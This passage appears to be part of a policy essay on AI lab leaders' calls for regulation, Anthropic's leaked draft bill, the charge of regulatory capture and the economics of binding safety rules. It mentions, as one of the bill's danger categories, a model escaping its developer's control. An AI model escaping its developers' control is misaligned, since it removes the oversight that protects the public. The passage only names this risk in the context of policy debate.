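The heads of the labs then went further. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House's "morally binding" accord, which Amodei told reporters was only "a start".

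On 30 November, Amodei outlined a possible law with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and undergo independent audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, with access similar to that of employees.
- Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- The government would have the power to block dangerous training or releases.

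*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

OpenAI's position is similar in some ways. On the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Brockman had earlier helped fund a political group that opposed a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, so OpenAI's leaders have not supported every binding rule. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said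 there was "no path forward without regulation".

These statements count against the idea that the labs' leaders are fully naive about what competition will do to them. Fear of rivals explains the statements better, and Anthropic's waiting period gives that explanation some support. Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days before using a frontier model in research to improve future models, but it wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. A lab would choose this combination if it thought it could risk only a short delay alone, but a longer one if its rivals also had to wait.

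But supporting a law that may never pass requires little sacrifice. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. His support will be easier to test after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and may bring binding rules to a vote.

### What did Anthropic ask for in private?

If a lab supported strict rules only for publicity, we might expect it to ask for weaker ones in private. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress therefore drew close attention when Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main terms:

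- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model. No other agency could suspend it.
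- Labs could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
- Federal law would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the draft made it much harder to block a model and set no standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price.

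The draft's section on state law was particularly awkward for Anthropic because, as Quartz (2026) reported, the company had said in June that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft put only some of the company's ideas into legal language. He promised to revise the section so that states would keep an important role.

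In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this reply inadequate. He argued that mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and defend its decision in court afterwards. To him, Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

Amodei later defended the company in a post, translated in the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026). He admitted that the draft would have overridden too much state law and that Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill. He had not read the text because he saw it as a quick attempt to put the company's public proposals into legal language.

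He also argued for involving the courts, on the grounds that agencies with unlimited power to block products often don't need to follow a careful process and can end up approving more than they should. He thought agencies that have to justify their decisions to a court may be stricter in practice. This is an argument for court review of the government's decisions, but the review could happen after a model has been blocked, as Mowshowitz wants.

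The draft gives some support to the suspicion that Anthropic asked for less in private than in public. But it is only one document, and the clause could be there through carelessness rather than calculation. The draft also shows why it is hard to treat a lab as a single person, since Anthropic sent Congress a text that its chief executive had never read.

Amodei's account of earlier bills is more favourable to Anthropic. During the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, he concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. He spent weeks on amendments to soften the industry's opposition, then called the governor to express Anthropic's cautious support. He says the company had prepared a stronger draft before it backed SB 53, and later supported stricter bills in several other states. Amodei is describing his own motives, but others can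 check which bills a company supports and what changes it requests.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November outline "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He argued that large labs could absorb the fixed costs of these rules but companies making many small, specialised models could not.

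Suppose audits cost $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of revenue for a company earning $67 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's recent rate, but 20% for a start-up earning $100 million. If the rule applied only above $500 million in revenue, like the main duties in SB 53, the cost would be at most 4% of revenue for any company it covered. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Safety advocates also worry about exempting smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

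In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's six-week training delay and 14-day waiting period partly meet that challenge, since no law required them. But the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the waiting period is far too short to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

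Self-interest and sincere concern can also lead to the same proposal. A law could make AI safer and still hurt Anthropic's smaller competitors, so a lab's benefiting from a law doesn't show that the law is bad. The lab's response to the terms that would burden it most, such as giving the government broad power to block its models or letting someone else choose its evaluators, is more revealing. A lab interested only in regulatory capture would support rules that burden others and resist terms like these.

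### When outsiders bear the harm

The field experiments on commitment devices mostly measure whether the person bound is better off. The pawnshop experiment, for instance, supports compulsory instalments because they saved money for borrowers who would have refused them. By that standard, a government would need evidence that a lab misjudges its own interests before forcing it to follow a safety rule.

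The case changes when other people could be harmed. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $10 million and reduces the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The accident would cause $50 billion in damage, so the safeguard is worth $50 million on average. But if the lab would bear only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard is worth $5 million to it. A lab that cared only about its own losses would refuse to pay for the safeguard, even if it had no present bias and predicted its own conduct perfectly.

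A mandate for labs therefore needs evidence that it would prevent more harm than it causes, whether or not the labs are naive. The harm it causes includes harm to people who would have benefited from faster progress. Amodei, for example, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so people could also die because of a long delay.

Outsiders also have a stake in who can set aside a lab's safety rules. When Laibson's worker refuses a deadline in order to stay flexible, the worker bears the consequences of any delay. If a lab sets aside a safety rule and turns out to be wrong, most of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision. Even a lab that judges its future conduct accurately may therefore set rules aside too readily.

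A national law may still fail to protect them if it doesn't bind foreign developers. Amodei argues that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise less careful Chinese projects would overtake them. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.
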